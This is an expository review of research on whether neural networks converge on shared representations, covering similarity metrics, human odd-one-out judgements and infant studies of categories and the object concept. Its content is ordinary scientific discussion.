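Gröger and colleagues applied this to Huh and colleagues' own test. They paired each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision networks from five families, giving 204 pairs, and compared them on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each score, they correlated the similarity within a pair with the language model's capability rank. A high correlation means that better language models resemble vision networks more.

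| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (the version defined above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (corrected for each input's match with itself) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA mostly disappeared, but the trend in mKNN did not change. The same split appeared in comparisons of language models with video networks. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but they found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size.

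All 204 pairs of vision networks and language models were more alike than chance on both kinds of score, so the two do share some overall layout. But Gröger and colleagues did not find good evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

They then asked whether the networks also agree on how close the neighbours are. They used a variant of CKA that gives much weight only to very close pairs, so the score depends mainly on the exact distances between near neighbours. The raw scores were close to 1, but the calibrated ones were about zero. They concluded that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are near which, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It is a weaker claim than Huh and colleagues', because networks that agree on all distances must also agree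 on neighbours, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances, as the cat, dog, car and bus show.

Shi and colleagues criticize the calibration because the threshold for a best score tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the most real agreement. Suppose two networks match best at a pair of layers with a chance level of 0.05, but another pair has a chance level of 0.40. Calibration then subtracts about 0.40 from a score that needed a much smaller correction. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibrating the best CKA changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems fair.

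Unbiased CKA fits neither account well. Its chance scores average zero at every width, and by Shi and colleagues' formula they are typically around 0.001 with 1,024 inputs. Calibration should therefore hardly have affected it, yet its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration.

### How local the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about the nearest 1%, which is not very near. If a collection has only three pictures of cars, the ten nearest neighbours of a car will include trucks and perhaps a petrol station, and two networks may share these neighbours because the collection has no closer matches.

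Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the pool of candidates. Between one vision network and one language model, mKNN fell from 0.135 with the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means the two networks shared about one neighbour in 125. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools, so much higher scores were still possible.

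With a large pool, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision network might be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours, *k*, with the pool so that it always covered the nearest 1%, agreement stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the pool with *k* fixed measures agreement at ever smaller distances, so part of the fall comes from the change of scale. The two groups mostly agree on the numbers. The agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is agreement about rough neighbourhoods.

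The trend with capability was also coarse. In a pool of a million, stronger language models still matched the vision network better on their nearest 1% of neighbours, but no longer on their ten nearest. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. The recent models did not continue the earlier upward trend when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, and their agreement with vision seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by two older benchmarks of predicting and understanding ordinary text.

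Captions that lack detail do not fully explain this. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. With long captions, the agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. They attribute the gap to CKA mostly reflecting a few broad divisions, while RSA measures the complete ordering. Some other figures fit this contrast between coarse and fine less well. By RSA, agreement on the ordering of photographs within a category reached 77–85% of the level for vision networks, and agreement on the ordering of whole categories reached a similar share (0.79 against at least 0.94).

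Coarse agreement may matter more than fine agreement when asking whether networks share concepts, since two people can both have the concept of a car and disagree about which cars are most alike. The evidence is consistent with networks sharing many broad categories but arranging the members differently, though a match between neighbourhoods is not enough to show a shared concept.

### Who is near whom, and how near

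CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on the sizes of similarities, while mKNN covers small neighbourhoods and depends only on which inputs are in them. Either of these differences could explain the contrast between the two scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them by adding a score that covers the whole set but depends only on which inputs are linked.

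You and colleagues compared networks using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects every input to every other, directly or through other inputs, while keeping the total length of the links as small as possible. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, this score rose with capability much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They infer that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to the structure of the whole set.

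The four items show why this inference is doubtful. In the first system the tree links cat to dog, dog to car and car to bus. In the second it links dog to cat, cat to bus and bus to car. The trees share two of their three links, and both shared links join nearest neighbours. They differ in the only link between the animals and the vehicles, which is the one that reflects the overall layout. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these made up about 88% of the links the trees shared, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with *k* = 1. The networks shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with network size.

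You and colleagues' other finding holds up better. They kept the shared neighbours and links fixed but gave each one less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. At a middling tolerance, a link whose lengths differed by 10% counted for about 0.39 of a link. As they tightened the tolerance in steps of ten, the neighbour score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score fell almost in parallel. Some fall is inevitable, since any difference in length now lowers the score. More informatively, the rise with capability also flattened. This agrees with Gröger and colleagues' finding that networks share neighbours but not distances, and extends it to links across the whole set.

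Why would networks agree on one and not the other? Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on attributes. On their model, a representation is a sum over the attributes that an object has, plus noise:

*representation = Σ (strength of attribute × direction of attribute) + noise*

An object's attributes are the same for every network, but the strength and direction with which a network represents each attribute depend on its design and training. A cat and a dog share many attributes, such as being furry and being a pet, so any good network will place them close together. How close depends on how much weight the network gives to fur. Bangachev and colleagues prove that in strong networks, where noise and interference between attributes are small, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are neighbours, while the overall geometry can still vary.

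The training objective can have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which two networks learn from the same relation between inputs but with different measures of error. With enough data, the order of all distances is the same in both networks, but the distances themselves differ, and more data does not remove the difference. Several of their predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet the assumptions of the proofs, so the analysis shows only one way the pattern could arise.

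Bangachev and colleagues also question how Gröger and colleagues explain the effect of width. Trained networks are far from random, and in the 30 sets of representations they examined, the directions for separate attributes got closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the raw representations did not. A wider network has more room to keep attributes from interfering with each other, so wide networks might really be more alike. This is a reasonable objection to the theory about random numbers, but it weakens the calibration less, because shuffling uses each network's actual activity and doesn't assume it is random. The networks Bangachev and colleagues examined had at most 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

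### Use and content

Even if all these disputes were settled, two networks with identical representations of every input, and so with RSA, CKA and mKNN scores of exactly 1, could still behave completely differently because their later layers could have different weights. One network might use the difference between animals and vehicles to determine its output, while the other might multiply that difference by zero.

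Conversely, doubling one of the numbers in a layer and halving every weight that multiplies it leaves a network's outputs exactly the same, but changes the distances between its representations and therefore its similarity scores. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show that simple two-layer networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. They add that a network whose outputs must be robust to small random changes in its weights has much less freedom, and must use representations suited to its task. If real networks are under this kind of pressure, similarity between their representations is some evidence that they compute in similar ways.

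*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter notion, representational similarity, which concerns the task of reconstructing the input. It guarantees similarity on every task that depends only on the input. But the guarantee is about the information available in the representations, and a network may leave most of that information unused. According to *Representation biases* (2025), many neuroscientists count activity as a representation only if they can reliably decode something from it and it affects what the system does.

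A similarity score also cannot establish what a representation is about. Landau and Keren argue that Fodor's puzzle about dogs and badly lit horses applies here too, because the scores only compare patterns of correlation. They see the width artefact as a practical instance of the problem, since larger networks offer more accidental correlations to mistake for content. The problem would remain even with perfect calibration. If every cow in the test photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that sorts them by animal and one that sorts them by background could still score as highly similar.

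## Everyday categories in infants, adults and networks

To compare babies, adults and networks with representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers need a table of similarities for each. A baby's table has to come from brain recordings, but an adult's can also come from choices between pictures.

### Two-month-olds in a scanner

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. While nursery rhymes played, the babies watched 36 pictures grow larger on a screen. The pictures showed three examples from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, food and shopping carts. After excluding scans with too much head movement, the researchers had data from 101 babies at two months and 44 at nine months,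 which they compared with data from 17 adults.

Because a single baby's data are extremely noisy, the researchers correlated the activity that one picture produced in one baby with the activity that another picture produced in another baby, then averaged the results over about 14,000 pairings of scans. They were most interested in the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. At two months, the average correlations there were tiny, all between −0.01 and 0.01, but they showed a consistent pattern of which pictures produced more similar activity.

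The two-month-olds' table of similarities correlated at 0.58 with the adults' table, and the nine-month-olds' at 0.65. Noise limits how high these correlations can go. Even the tables from two halves of the two-month-old group correlated at only 0.74 with each other, after a correction for the smaller samples. The results hold only for groups. A baby's table at two months was no more similar to her table at nine months than to another baby's.

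Two pictures of cats could produce similar brain activity just because cats have similar outlines, so O'Doherty and colleagues controlled for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the pictured objects before measuring how well a division into animate and inanimate things fitted the remaining pattern. The correlation was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A division of the inanimate things into large and small fitted less well (0.09, 0.30 and 0.26). Babies' looking behaviour shows no sensitivity to these divisions until about ten months, so the brain seems to carry the information long before there is evidence that babies use it.

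"Animate" may overstate what the babies' brains distinguish. Rubber ducks, one of the 12 categories, grouped with the animals at every age. Adults know a rubber duck isn't alive, so this part of the brain probably sorts at least partly by looks. Four simple controls can't rule out grouping by more complicated visual features, such as having a head. The researchers also picked pictures that produced strong and distinct responses in adults, so the resemblance might be weaker for objects in general. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty herself asks whether babies who can distinguish a cat know what it is or what it means.

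The team also showed the pictures to three versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network: one with random weights, one trained on labelled photographs, and one trained on unlabelled photographs. The trained versions matched the brain better than the untrained one at every age. The ventral cortex matched the network's later layers best, even at two months, and training with labels made little difference to the overall pattern for infants.

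A network can therefore learn features like those behind the babies' categories from pictures alone, but this doesn't show that the babies learned theirs. They had only two months of rather blurry visual experience, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether rapid learning or something present from birth explains the result.

### Faces at four months

In recordings from electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), categories appear later. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, showed 45 babies a rapid stream of grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars. About four pictures appeared each second, and every fifth one came from the same category. If a baby's brain responds differently to faces, for example, its activity should contain a rhythm that repeats whenever a face appears.

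Yan and colleagues found this rhythm for faces at four to six months but not at three to four months. Limbs, corridors and characters produced it from six to eight months. They also tried to identify what each baby was looking at by comparing its recording with those of other babies. They correctly identified faces for 64% of the four- to six-month-olds and 93% of the six- to eight-month-olds, where guessing would give 20%.

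The two methods may pick up different parts of the brain, which would explain how two-month-olds can have a dozen categories when three-month-olds don't yet have one for faces. O'Doherty and colleagues found no consistent pattern at two months in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region towards the side of the brain that responds to objects in adults. The tables from two halves of the group correlated only 0.03 there, although the signal was about as good as in early visual areas. Yan and colleagues looked for their rhythm with electrodes over the sides of the head, and O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the late development in EEG studies reflects these lateral regions. An earlier fMRI study of two- to ten-month-olds, which Yan and colleagues discuss, partly supports this. It found responses specific to faces and places in ventral regions but not lateral ones, and responses specific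 to bodies in lateral regions but not ventral ones.

The experiments also differed in other ways. The babies in the scanner saw each picture for three seconds on a plain background, while those in the EEG study saw each one for less than a quarter of a second on a scrambled background. O'Doherty and colleagues didn't test faces, and they averaged over 101 babies, while Yan and colleagues had 14 to 17 in each age group. Yan and colleagues think it unlikely that they missed categories in the youngest babies, because the same amount of data was enough to detect them in older ones. But younger babies' responses could be smaller, and the same amount of data might then miss them. The difference in location is a plausible explanation. Using both methods on babies looking at the same pictures would be a good test of it.

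Findings also differ on how complex babies' representations are. In *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, Xie, Hoehl and colleagues (2022) recorded EEG from 40 babies aged six to eight months as they looked at toys, headless bodies, houses and faces. Category information peaked about 0.42 seconds after a picture appeared, compared with 0.15 seconds in adults. The babies' activity matched only the middle layers of an image-recognition network, while adults' activity matched layers at every stage. O'Doherty and colleagues found that activity in much younger babies matched late layers, but they measured it in the ventral cortex, so location could explain this difference too.

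### Choosing the odd one out

Adults can tell researchers which things seem alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least similar to the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of an abacus, a beetle and a bison. Most people would probably pick the abacus. If a ladybird replaced the abacus, the bison would be the odd one out. Showing each pair with many different third objects gives a general measure of how similar the two are, without asking people to rate it numerically.

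Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that have an ordinary English name. More than 12,000 people recruited online have provided 4.7 million usable choices, which cover about 0.44% of the over one billion possible sets of three objects. People often disagree, so even an ideal predictor could match only 67% of individual choices, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). Guessing would match 33%, so a network that agrees with people 60% of the time is doing well.

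To find out what the choices depend on, researchers give each object *i* a list of numbers *x(i)*, none of them negative and most of them zero. The similarity of two objects is

*S(i, j) = x(i) · x(j)*

and the probability that someone picks *k* as the odd one out is

*P(k) = exp S(i, j) / [ exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k) ]*

Suppose the first number in each list stands for being an animal and the second for being small. The beetle has the list (1.5, 1), the bison (1.5, 0) and the abacus (0, 1). The similarity is 2.25 for beetle and bison, 1 for beetle and abacus, and 0 for bison and abacus. The formula gives a 72% chance that someone rejects the abacus, 21% for the bison and 8% for the beetle.

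A program starts with random lists of numbers and adjusts them until they predict people's choices as well as possible. Researchers name each dimension only afterwards, by looking at which objects score highest on it. The 4.7 million choices produced 66 dimensions, and *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples. Ruling out negative numbers makes the dimensions easier to name, because one can't cancel out another.

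### Meaning and appearance

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models, both now several generations old, the same 4.7 million questions. GPT-3.5 accepted only text, so it was given a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 was given the photographs. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers, exactly as for people.

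Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black and tube-shaped things. The models divided objects into finer kinds, with separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear, for instance. GPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising because it worked from dictionary-style descriptions of objects, but Gemini had no dimension for red or black even though its input included colour.

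Image classifiers err in the other direction. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network can't answer questions, so they compared its activity for three photographs at a time and counted the one outside the most similar pair as its choice of odd one out. They recovered 70 dimensions from 20 million of these choices, compared with 68 from people's choices using the same method.

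Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly visual or semantic (about what a thing is or what it is for). Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions.

The overall similarity tables for people and VGG-16 correlated 0.55, so either accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched dimensions reached 0.80, but even good matches could be misleading. On one dimension that looked like "animal" in both, people's scores were consistently high for animals, but the network gave some animals very low scores and gave high scores to cages and mesh. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so this may be another case of the cows-and-grass problem.

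Mahner and colleagues also checked which dimensions mattered for each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out for different reasons. For example, given ginger, granola and an iron, both might pick the iron, but people would do so because the other two are food, and the network because the other two are brown and lumpy. If that's common, agreement on ordinary triplets is a poor guide to what the network would pick if the iron were also brown and lumpy.

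The contrast between the two studies suggests that a network's training data and task largely determine which human dimensions it picks up. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* tests the effect of the task more cleanly, by comparing vision networks with identical designs, training pictures and starting weights. Some had learned to predict category labels, and others to reproduce a language model's representations. The second group matched people's similarity judgements better. Under category labels, a cat is no closer to a dog than to a bus, so training on them does little directly to teach a network which categories are related.

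How human-like a model seems also depends on whether researchers examine its answers or its internal activity. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes in pictures and text. A similarity table based on its answers correlated 0.70 with people's. A table based on its internal activity correlated only 0.42 with people's and 0.38 with the table from its own answers, perhaps partly because the activity came from the visual part of the model, before the language part had processed it. For Llama 3.1, which only reads text, the tables from the two methods correlated about equally with people's (0.51 and 0.49).

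### Near and distant relations

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks fail more on some kinds of comparison than on others. They collected new odd-one-out choices at three levels. Coarse triplets had three quite different things, fine triplets had three things from the same category, and class-boundary triplets had two things from one class and one from another.

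They also tried to make the networks more human-like. They fitted a linear transformation to a strong vision network's representations so that the transformed version predicted people's choices on THINGS. They then used this "teacher" to generate choices for about 10 million triplets of new photographs, and trained other networks to match them. The percentages below show how often the networks' choices matched those of the majority of people.

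| Level | Before training on the teacher's judgements | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Class boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

A network can score higher than people because the right answer is the majority's choice, and individuals often depart from it.

Before the extra training, networks were good at deciding which two of three pictures belonged to the same class. They were much worse at deciding which of three different classes was the odd one out. One image classifier scored 36% on this task, barely above guessing, and represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the networks with extra training. More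 recent models may have closed some of this gap.

These results are some evidence against the view that capable networks arrive at human concepts unaided. Networks trained on different tasks organised the pictures quite differently at first, and became much more alike only after learning from human judgements. So at least for relations between distant categories, much of the convergence came from those judgements.

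A more favourable reading is that the original network already carried most of the information needed to judge a lizard more like a fish than like a fruit, but that information had too little weight in its similarities. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets, not far below the ceiling of about 67%, and its linear transformation can't add information about a picture because it can only stretch, shrink and mix what is already in a representation.

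The extra training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when networks had to learn new classes from one labelled example each. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains could mean that the human arrangement of categories reflects something real about the world, but people chose the classes in these tests, so a more human-like network would have an advantage regardless.

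### Typical and untypical members

People don't treat all members of a category equally. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and few are sure whether a plaster counts as clothing. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have this structure too. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the ratings with representations in more than 40 models.

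A program first sorted each model's representations into as many groups as there were human categories. Overlap with the human categories was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input layers, which represent each word without context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. Older methods that only count or predict which words occur near each other also did about as well as many modern models, which suggests that broad categories are easy to extract from text.

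Most models, however, captured human typicality poorly. If a model has human-like typicality, its representation of a robin should be closer than that of a penguin to the centre of its bird category. The correlation between closeness to the centre and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models.

Those correlations come from the input layers, which limits what they show. When "penguin" appears in a sentence about birds, later layers could still compute how typical a penguin is. Asking a model to rate penguins would be a different test, and Du and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL show that a model's answers can be much more human-like than its internal distances. Shani and colleagues could also study only models with open internals, which excluded the strongest ones at the time. Their finding is good evidence that a model's word representations don't directly encode typicality,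 but weaker evidence that models lack it altogether.

Shani and colleagues have a broader explanation, which is that language models compress more than people do. They score a set of categories by

*cost = complexity + β × spread*

where a lower cost is better and *β* sets the balance between the two terms. Complexity is how much an item's category reveals about which item it is. With eight items in two equal categories, naming the category halves the possibilities, which is one bit of information. A separate category for each item would give three bits, and a single category for everything would give none. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category.

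On this measure, the models' groups were more efficient than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that people keep "inefficient" categories because the extra detail is useful for other purposes. That may be true, but the comparison probably favours the models, because spread is a distance within a model's representations and the sorting program chose its groups to keep that distance small. Human categories would probably score as less efficient even if they were perfectly efficient for human minds.

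Compression isn't necessarily a defect. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models slowly approach optimal compression as they train, and that how close a model gets helps predict its benchmark performance. Whether two systems share concepts depends on which details each discards. If they agree on which things are birds but disagree about which birds are typical, they may well classify borderline cases differently.

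### Matches with the brain

Language models' representations also match brain activity in people looking at pictures. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers gave a language model, MPNet, only the captions that other people had written for the photographs. Its representations predicted activity across much of the higher-level visual cortex.

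The match was close enough for the researchers to predict a caption's representation from a person's brain activity. They then picked the caption with the nearest representation from 3.1 million others, and it often described the scene accurately. A list of the objects in the picture, the caption's nouns alone and its verbs alone all matched the brain activity less well than the full caption did. The model's representation of the whole sentence therefore captured something about the scene beyond a list of its contents.

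But MPNet's representation captured only part of the sentence's meaning. When Doerig and colleagues scrambled the word order, the new representations correlated 0.91 with the originals and matched brain activity about equally well. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words, so MPNet would probably represent them as nearly the same. People who see the two scenes can easily tell who is chasing whom. A model's representations could therefore correlate highly with brain activity without capturing this difference at all.

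The captions also come from people, so some of the match may reflect what human observers notice. The same caveat applies to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which reports that the concepts a language model infers from context converge on a shared structure that predicts people's judgements and brain activity. It concludes that text is enough to learn important aspects of human concepts.

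Du and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much seeing the pictures adds. In an RSA comparison, dimensions from GPT-3.5 matched brain activity about 60% as well as dimensions from people's own choices did, and Gemini's matched about 85% as well. When they instead fitted a separate prediction for each small volume of brain, GPT-3.5 reached 90% and Gemini nearly equalled the human dimensions. A fitted prediction can weight each dimension as needed, so it penalizes a model less for having the right information in the wrong proportions.

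*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in vision networks of various designs and found some that recur across networks, including ones that reflect meaning as well as simple image features. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* then compared 162 vision networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognising objects. The more a network's dimensions recurred in other networks, the better it predicted the monkeys' brain activity, with a correlation of 0.74. Macaques don't read captions or learn the names of categories, so this is some of the better evidence that networks and brains pick up the same structure from the visual world. But the correlation doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were, and it could be just as high if every network predicted the monkeys'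 activity rather badly.

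## The object concept in infants

The two-month-olds in the scanner saw each picture on a plain background. At home, a baby is more likely to see a cup half hidden behind a teapot, and has to work out where the cup ends before recognising it. Many developmental psychologists think babies do this with a general concept of an object, which covers cups, shoes and things they have never seen.

### Spelke's definition

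For Spelke, an object is a bounded body that holds together, moves on a continuous path, doesn't pass through other bodies and moves them only by touching them. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, derives this from four principles about surfaces. Two of them, cohesion and boundedness, together amount to

*two surface points lie on the same object if and only if an unbroken path of connected surface links them*

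Under the principles of cohesion and boundedness, two surface points belong to the same object if and only if a path of connected surface points links them. Cohesion is the "only if" half of this rule and boundedness is the "if" half. A gap between two surfaces breaks the path, and so does one surface sliding against another.

Continuity follows from cohesion because an object whose points always stay connected can't move from one place to another without crossing the space between. Solidity follows from boundedness. Two objects can't share a point, because a point can't be separated from itself. So if each place holds at most one surface point, two objects can't be in the same place.

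The other two principles help when part of the scene is hidden. The rigidity principle is that babies see objects as moving without bending if they can, so they take two surfaces that move differently as two objects. The principle of no action at a distance is that babies expect separate objects to move independently. If two surfaces move together and no gap is visible between them, babies take them as parts of one object.

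Leslie and Kaldy (2001) call the result a "Spelke object" and note that its path through space and time is what makes it one particular object. The definition doesn't mention shape, colour or use. It also treats some things that adults separate as one object. For example, a horse and its rider touch and move together, so they count as one object until the baby knows something about horses or people.

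### The partly hidden rod

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested how four-month-olds see an object whose middle is hidden. The babies watched a black rod move from side to side behind a wooden block, with only the rod's two ends showing. Once they had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap where the block had been. The pieces should seem new to babies who had seen the ends as one rod, and the whole rod should seem new to any who had seen only two separate ends.

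The table gives the average change in looking time, in seconds, between the last habituation trial and the first sight of each test display. Each row is a different group of 16 babies.

| What the babies saw first | Connected | With a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top of the rod moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
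| Rod above and irregular red shape below, moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

The babies treated the rod's visible ends as connected only when the ends moved together behind a block that stayed still. When the rod was still, they seem to have had no expectation about the hidden part. They had seen the ends, because in another experiment they noticed a gap large enough to change the visible parts as well. The 32-second effect came mostly from the first pair of test trials and was gone by the second pair.

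The last row distinguishes the object concept from visual features. The rod and the red shape differed in colour and texture, and their edges didn't line up, yet the babies treated them as one thing. Adults also saw one object, but less strongly than with the plain rod. According to Spelke, young infants can detect aligned edges and differences in colour but don't use them to divide a scene into objects.

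Infants use the motion of the object itself, not the motion of its image. In a later experiment that Spelke describes, four-month-olds sat in a moving chair. They took the rod as one object when it moved with them, so that its image stayed in the same place in their visual field, but not when the rod was still and only its image moved. Four-month-olds who held two rings under a cloth also took them as one object if the rings moved rigidly together and as two if they moved separately. A detector for edges, or for matching movement in an image, couldn't account for all of these results.

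### The rotating screen

Some of the rod was always in view, but in the rotating-screen experiment the whole box was hidden when the screen swung through the space where it stood. To see anything wrong with this full swing, a baby needs to know that the box is still in the same spot and that a screen can't pass through it. The baby also has to remember the box for the three seconds or so between the box going out of sight and the screen reaching it.

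The 21 babies in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* looked longer when the screen swung all the way over than when it stopped at the box. They did so on all three pairs of test trials, regardless of which event they saw first. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) found the same preference in babies aged four and a half months, and in those aged three and a half months who habituated quickly.

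In experiments where nothing rotates, infants also react when one solid object appears to pass through another. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a 1992 experiment in which a ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if the ball was on the far side of the wall than if it had stopped at the wall.

### One thing or two

If babies track objects by their paths, they should be able to count hidden objects from the paths alone. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested this with ten-month-olds. A toy duck came out from the left of one screen and went back, and then an identical duck came out from the right of a second screen and went back. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenter took the screens away, the babies looked for an average of 9.3 seconds at one duck and 7.5 seconds at two. Without the earlier movements,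 they looked slightly longer at two objects than at one. They apparently worked out that a single duck couldn't have made both appearances.

Xu and Carey then used one wide screen and two different toys. A duck came out on the left and a white foam ball on the right, never both at once. Adults conclude that there must be two things behind the screen. The ten-month-olds gave no sign of this:

| | One toy revealed | Two toys revealed |
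|---|---|---|
| No toys shown beforehand | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Duck and ball shown in turn | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Both shown together first, then in turn | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |

Babies like looking at two different toys, so the test is whether this preference shrinks. It disappeared when the babies had briefly seen both toys at the same time, but not when their only evidence that there were two toys was the difference between a duck and a ball. They had noticed this difference, since babies got bored when they saw the same toy repeatedly but not when they saw a duck and a ball in turn.

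The result in the last row is weaker than the rod result, because the babies only lost a preference and never looked longer at the unexpected single toy. But experiments using other methods gave similar results. Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, showed ten-month-olds a cup perched on a shoe. The babies treated the pile as two things if they had seen the cup move separately from the shoe, but not from their knowledge of cups and shoes alone. Twelve-month-olds didn't need to see the cup move. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, found a similar change by the first birthday when babies searched for the toys by hand.

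Xu and Carey conclude that babies have the concept of an object before they have concepts such as "cup" or "duck". This may be too strong, because Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) found in *Object individuation in young infants* that babies well under ten months can use the difference between a box and a ball in a simpler task, where the screen is too narrow to hide both. A later review by Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, still reports that babies typically succeed on Xu and Carey's own task near the end of the first year. It is safer to conclude that paths are an earlier and more reliable guide to how many things there are than differences between the objects.

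### From looking longer to expecting

Babies' looking times are facts about their eyes, and the step to what they expect takes several premises. For the rotating screen, the argument runs:

1. Babies look longer at the full swing than at the partial one when the box is in the way.
2. Nothing else about the full swing, such as its length or its lighting, explains the difference.
3. The difference isn't a preference for what is new, or for what is familiar, after habituation.
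4. So the babies' looking depends on the box being in the screen's path.
5. The box is out of sight when the screen reaches it, so the babies must still represent it, and represent it as something that blocks the screen.

In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) consider experiments in which infants look longer at an event that violates an expectation than at one that fits it. Given suitable controls, they conclude that the infants have the expectation, notice the violation and are surprised by it. By "surprised" they mean only that the infants' attention increases.

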